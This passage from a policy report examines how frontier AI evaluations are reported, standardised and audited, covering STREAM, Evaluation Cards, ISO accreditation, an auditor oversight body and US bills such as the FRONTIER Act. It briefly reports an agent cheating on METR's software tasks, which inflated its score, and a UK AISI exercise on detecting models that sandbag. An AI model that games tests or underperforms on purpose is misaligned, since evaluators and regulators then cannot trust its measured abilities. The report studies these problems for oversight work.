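| STREAM | The danger tested, scoring, elicitation, results, human comparison, interpretation | Outside readers; an independent third party for sensitive details |
| Evaluation Cards | Settings, documentation of the benchmark, who ran the test | Software compares published records |

The Network's guidance is the most practical of the government documents, but it doesn't fully cover tests of agents, such as METR's software tasks. It recommends limiting internet access, isolating the test environment and scanning transcripts for cheating, but it doesn't specify how to score the cheating that evaluators find, which was the problem METR faced. The Network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

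**The American testing standard** will be even more general. NIST decided not to prescribe particular methods because the field is changing too quickly. It plans to send the finished draft to the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, and the draft may be rewritten after that. In July 2026, ten months after comments on the outline were due, NIST still listed only the outline. An evaluator who needs instructions now will get more from the Network or from CAISI's draft.

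STREAM is much more specific. McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff from METR and SecureBio, consulted 23 experts and wrote a three-page template for developers. Its most useful questions are about interpretation, including what result would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluator committed to those criteria before the test. A developer that has promised to treat any score above 60% as dangerous will find it harder to dismiss a score of 65%. The report should also disclose how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

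STREAM also calls for a description of how the test works, because developers sometimes change a published test. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it replaced the multiple-choice questions in a laboratory test with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers need to know about the change before comparing the score with earlier ones.

When a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues want an independent third party, such as a government institute, to see it and add a statement to the report. They say STREAM assesses only the reporting. A company could therefore get full marks for describing a poor test well.

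**Evaluation Cards** provide the best evidence of how much current reports leave out. Reuel and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They found the following gaps:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on the length of the model's output was missing for 95.6%.
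- The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.
- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.
- Where developers and outsiders had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6%.

These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave unreported. Much of the data comes from automatic converters and public leaderboards, so a setting that appears only in a long PDF could count as missing, though readers who rely on leaderboards don't see it either.

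The system gives no grades and sets no pass mark, and a complete record can still mislead. An evaluator could fill in every basic setting for GPT-5.6 Sol and publish "270 hours" without mentioning the cheating. Cards like these help find gaps, but a person who understands the test still has to read the results.

### Should everyone use the same methods?

UK AISI argues in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that agreement on good practice should make evaluations easier to compare. In Reuel and colleagues' data, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure. Some of these differences are due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for, but different prompts and settings can also change scores. Without common methods, a buyer or regulator may not be able to tell whether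 a model scored higher because it is better or because its evaluator gave it more attempts.

In July 2026, the US agency NIST launched a programme that tests different models on hidden data with the same metrics and scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme's first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

The argument against uniform tests is that developers will train models to pass them, deliberately or not. Max Fenkell of Scale AI said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests. Scale therefore hides the data for its new benchmark of 600 chemistry questions.

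A compulsory test can also remain in force after it stops being useful. If a regulator had required METR's software tasks at the start of 2026, by June developers would have had to use a test that METR didn't trust to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) instead gives organisations a four-stage method for designing tests around their own needs. That flexibility suits a hospital choosing software, but a frontier developer could use it to choose the test that makes its model look safest.

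Evaluators should standardise some parts of an evaluation and leave others open. The Network recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to measure the most each model can do. The rule for counting cheating is part of scoring, so evaluators should fix it before they see any results. Otherwise, an evaluator could choose between 11 hours and 270 hours after learning which number the developer would prefer. METR avoided this by keeping its standard method and publishing the alternatives beside it.

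The tasks should change as models improve, and evaluators should keep some of them secret, as SecureBio does. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for mistakes like the grading errors that the Princeton researchers found in τ-bench, a customer-service test. When the researchers used only tasks with correct answer keys, almost every agent looked better at predicting its own success. An independent reviewer of the kind McCaslin and colleagues propose could check the answer keys for secret tests.

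Common reporting rules are easier to defend than common tests, because publishing the number of attempts or the margin of error doesn't teach a model the answers. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that participants in the Network's discussions agreed that report templates are useful but did not agree on how flexible they should be. A short compulsory core would be a sensible compromise. It could cover the claim, the exact model, the settings, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and refusals, and the uncertainty, much as OpenAI's playbook suggests. Evaluators could add whatever else their test requires.

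## Who checks the evaluators, and how an auditing system could be built

A compulsory reporting rule does little unless somebody notices when an evaluator breaks it. Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, and a company that wants to hire one has no good way to tell who is competent. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown of the AI assurance firm BABL AI says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies mostly call one of a few well-known names. (Fathom is an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI.)

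Turning a written standard into a working audit system requires someone to confirm that evaluators are competent before they start, someone to inspect their finished work, a reason for developers to submit to audits, and enough qualified people to carry them out. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audit systems in finance, health and the environment. It finds that they vary widely in design and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable. For example, Gujarat had qualified pollution auditors and a regulator, but the state let the factories hire the auditors.

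### What the international standards can certify

In most industries, a laboratory or certifier checks the product, and an accreditation body checks the laboratory or certifier. Britain's accreditation body is UKAS. These organisations work to shared standards from ISO and IEC, and four of the standards could apply to AI evaluation:

| Standard | Who it covers | What accreditation could confirm | What it couldn't confirm |
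|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A team runs a particular test competently | A model that does well on the test is safe |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspectors are competent and impartial when they examine, say, how a company guards its weights | How much security is enough |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certifier applies a published standard consistently | That a frontier model is safe, while no agreed standard defines this |
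| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | A certifier can judge how a company organises its AI work | What any particular model can do |

The laboratory standard fits model testing best. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a page by an American accreditation body, accreditation covers a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and the validity of its results, but only for specific tests. Suppose SecureBio sought accreditation for a virology test. An assessor could watch the staff run it, ask how they checked the answer key, and repeat the margin-of-error calculation. If SecureBio wrote a test of laboratory agents six months later, the accreditation wouldn't automatically cover it. That is a problem because tests in this field quickly stop being useful.

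Laboratories also check their instruments against a known reference. A technician can test a scale with a one-kilogram weight, but nobody has a reference model whose exact tendency to deceive is known. Models with planted flaws are a partial substitute. An accreditor could give the same models to three evaluators and compare what they find. The blue team did poorly in UK AISI's sandbagging exercise, so it would be hard to accredit anyone to detect which models sandbag.

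Inspection relies more on professional judgement, so ISO/IEC 17020 suits work like METR's tests of companies' monitoring systems. Product certification can't begin until there are detailed criteria, which the Appia Foundation may eventually supply.

ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of the four written for AI. It came out in July 2025 and, according to ISO (2025), sets extra requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that this certification market is new, so auditors need their own competence criteria. Customers shouldn't treat the certificate as a judgment of the model, because a certified developer might have clear responsibilities, regular risk reviews and good records, and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

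Accreditation bodies have also done little to adapt their rules to AI. UKAS issued two bulletins on AI in March 2026, both about assessors' own use of AI. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) states that neither bulletin adds any requirement for accreditation.

### An auditor of auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. It would set standards for auditors, accredit them and inspect their work. It could fine an auditor for serious failures or take away its accreditation. A government would give final approval to the standards. The body could pay its staff more than a government agency, which matters when AI companies are hiring the same experts.

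A body that oversees AI auditors could best check their work by repeating some audits. It would give a second team the same access as the first and see whether it reached the same conclusion. Suppose the first team reports that a company has good control of its AI agents, and the second disagrees. If both teams read the same logs but weighed them differently, the criteria are probably too vague. If the first team never opened the logs, the body has a reason to punish it.

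The proposed accreditation scheme has a basic tier that covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work on an audit. This is sensible, because a virologist who writes test questions doesn't need to be a qualified auditor, as long as a qualified auditor takes responsibility for the report. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

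The proposed body would have several sources of money and many board members from outside both AI and auditing, to make it hard to capture. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members. This should protect the body from control by any one government, but it could slow the body down if the governments disagree about what counts as an acceptable risk.

Nobody has created such a body, though California came somewhat close. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version of the bill that would have set up an AI Standards and Safety Commission, and names Fathom as the bill's source. The final law gives a narrower job to an existing state agency.

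### Private verifiers with a public licence

Under Fathom's plan, the government defines the result it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve it. These independent verification organisations compete and choose their own methods. Fathom argues that competition will improve the methods, whereas a test written into law would soon be out of date.

The main federal version is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts a developer as "very large" if it has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Those companies would also need a licensed verifier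 to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough, which matters most when a company's own framework is weak.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

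The bill's definition of "good enough" is weaker. A model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Few people would call that acceptable, and a verifier could also reach almost any answer by adjusting its forecast of the benefits.

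The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was at fault for not making it. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but it might also lead them to fill every report with warnings to protect themselves in case something goes wrong.

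The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats take control of both chambers in January. If the current Congress ends without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

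California has passed two related laws, both signed on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets verifiers charge companies market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result, and it does not require developers to hire a verifier.

The second law, AB 1405, is stricter. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They may not discuss a job with a company while they audit it, or audit work they had a major part in as its employee during the previous 12 months (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). In an audit covered by this law, the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic would have had to step aside, whereas AEF-1 required only disclosure. The final law dropped an earlier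 draft's ban on auditors joining the company for a year after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the law's.

Virginia has only ordered a study. Fathom (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill ordering it in April, after the bill passed by votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0.

### Capture, lenient auditors and speed

In the third design, governments do the testing themselves, as the European Commission can. Some members of Congress prefer this. The opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, cites newspaper reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thinks outside audits alone aren't enough.

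Capture is possible under all three designs. Public testing is the most exposed to politics, as CAISI's director found after four days in the job. Licensing under the FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who grants licences, and that official could favour verifiers that the administration or the industry likes. Expert panels would advise on licences, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent. Both safeguards are useful, but neither group could overrule the official. A board whose members answer to several governments would be harder to capture.

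The biggest weakness of private verification is that **verifiers may compete by being lenient**. Fathom hopes they will compete by designing better tests, but they could also write gentler reports, which a developer that chooses its own verifier may prefer. The threat of losing a licence should discourage this, but only if failures come to light, and catastrophes are rare. A careless verifier could keep its clients for years, as the credit-rating agencies did before 2008. An auditor of auditors could catch the carelessness before a disaster by repeating the audit. Better still, the overseer could assign verifiers to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Public testing avoids this problem because a company can't choose a different government team.

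Fathom's case is strongest on speed. A verifier can replace a test that is no longer useful without waiting for a new law. The FRONTIER Act partly undermines this advantage, because each verifier must submit a plan listing its tests and methods, and it can lose its licence if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. The plan must also explain how the methods will keep up with the technology, so a verifier's speed depends heavily on how quickly officials accept changes. Government teams can change their tests too, but they struggle to hire. An earlier draft of the federal legislation tried to fix this with $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and salaries above the normal government scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

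These designs work better together. Licensed verifiers could do the routine work, a separate body could repeat a sample of it, and government teams could handle classified tests. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require officials to write rules for repeat audits, but it allows any other rule reasonably necessary to run the licensing system, so officials could probably require these audits without new legislation.

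### Why a developer would submit

A legal duty is the most dependable source of demand for audits because it also applies to companies that would rather avoid scrutiny. Illinois's annual audit requirement is the only such duty in the United States, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and examines its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state. An unfavourable audit would therefore be hard to hide, although the company could still redact the most interesting parts.

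OpenAI also says it wants a national requirement for independent technical assessments, according to CIO Dive. Its support is a reason to watch the details, particularly who chooses the verifier. But it doesn't show that the rules would be weak, since a company that expects to be audited anyway has good reason to prefer one set of rules to several.

Customers can create demand for audits that no law requires. Linford & Co's *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (2026) describes how this happened with SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines how a technology company protects its customers' data. Large buyers began asking for them, and within a few years a supplier could hardly win a big contract without one. Linford & Co is an audit firm and would profit if AI followed the same path. Brundage and colleagues want governments to start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for health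 and defence. But buyers may care more about having a certificate on file than about what the auditor did. Purchasing rules also can't influence a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't put selling products first.

Insurers might ask for audits too, but many existing policies don't make clear whether they cover harm from AI. Some insurers want to exclude it, and regulators often have to approve the exclusion first. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide these requests quickly, because a company that knew it had no cover would have to buy some, and the new insurer could insist on an audit. They expect this to work mainly for everyday risks, such as a hospital chatbot that gives the wrong dose, and less well for the uncertain dangers of building frontier models.

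Investors have mixed motives. An audit could protect them from buying shares in a company with a hidden problem. But shareholders also gain from an early launch, and they can't lose more than they invested, however much damage a model does to others.

The risk of lawsuits could encourage developers to get audits or discourage them. In a California case about harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. This gives careful developers a reason to get one without granting them immunity. But Cooley warns that regulators can use audit reports to decide where to look, and that the reports can become evidence against the company. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in their audits, which could limit what auditors see.

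Auditors also worry about lawsuits. Their fees are small compared with the damage a frontier model could do, so a cautious firm might refuse to audit the most dangerous models. The earlier federal draft would have protected verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. That goes too far, because it would protect careless verifiers too. A better rule would protect only auditors who followed the accepted standards, as Brundage and colleagues propose for their safe harbours.

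### How many people there are

There are few public figures on evaluation capacity. The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve member organisations, and the teams METR and Apollo Research have placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI have twelve people in total.

As a rough estimate, suppose each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had one AAL-2 audit a year, and each audit took 15 people six months. The audits would need the equivalent of 45 people working full time, and repeating a fifth of them would take another nine. The figure of 15 is a guess, but even if it were halved, the audits without the repeats would need almost twice as many people as METR and Apollo have in those two teams.

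The small number of developers also makes it harder for an auditor to avoid depending on any one client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence if it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm whose only income came from auditing all six companies for equal fees would get about 17% from each, which is over both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI might need a higher threshold. A large accounting firm would stay under the limit because most of its income comes from elsewhere, which is one reason to expect such firms to enter the market.

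Accounting firms know how to gather evidence and stand behind a signed opinion, but they don't usually know how to make a model reveal a hidden ability. Specialist evaluators have the opposite problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest teams that combine the two, with one lead auditor responsible for everything. They also propose training academics to work on audits part time and letting people who recently left AI companies do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. These former employees bring badly needed expertise, but the lead auditor has to know enough to notice if one is going easy on old colleagues.

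In 2025, California's government estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That would pay for five to ten AAL-2 audits at the lowest price Brundage and colleagues give. The register would mainly enrol auditors and receive complaints about them, so a body that repeated audits would probably cost much more.

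### From AEF-1 to accreditation

The easiest first step is for someone other than the evaluator to check completed AEF-1 checklists. Brundage and colleagues want companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund a public watchdog to do this and publish figures on audit capacity at least quarterly. This requires no new law and could begin now. It could stall if developers kept their contracts with evaluators secret, because the watchdog couldn't tell whether an evaluator had been free to publish.

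The next step is to replace words like "sufficient" with requirements an outsider can check. For example, an evaluator could list every access request the developer refused, with the dates. California's working groups could help, since SB 813 requires the state to consult them on standards and criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what is practical, but they also have an interest in keeping the requirements light. The groups could also spend 2027 debating wording.

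Accreditation could start with a few narrow tests, since accreditors who wait until they can cover everything may never begin. A multiple-choice biology test is a good candidate because two teams that run it on the same model should get nearly the same score. Tests for deception should come later, once evaluators can reliably find planted flaws. The main obstacles are that someone has to supply suitable models and that there may be too few teams in each speciality to compare.

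Accreditation will remain optional until a law or a large buyer requires it, and the first compulsory audits in the United States may come before any state has approved an auditor. Illinois's first audits are due from January 2028. California's criteria for verifiers are due by the same date, but its register of auditors could open as late as January 2029. Illinois could reduce the problem by publishing guidance in 2027 on which auditors it will accept.

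Congress could change this timetable. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override the Illinois audit requirement and require federal audits instead within a year of becoming law. According to the report relayed by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only less strict state laws. The worst result would be a law that cancelled the state audits while the federal licensing rules were delayed, because developers would then face neither.

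A body with the power to inspect and punish auditors would probably come last, because it needs both a law and enough finished audits to inspect. Fathom points out that other professions usually built such institutions after a crisis, as American accounting did. Lawmakers could likewise put off inspections of AI auditors until an audited company has a disaster.
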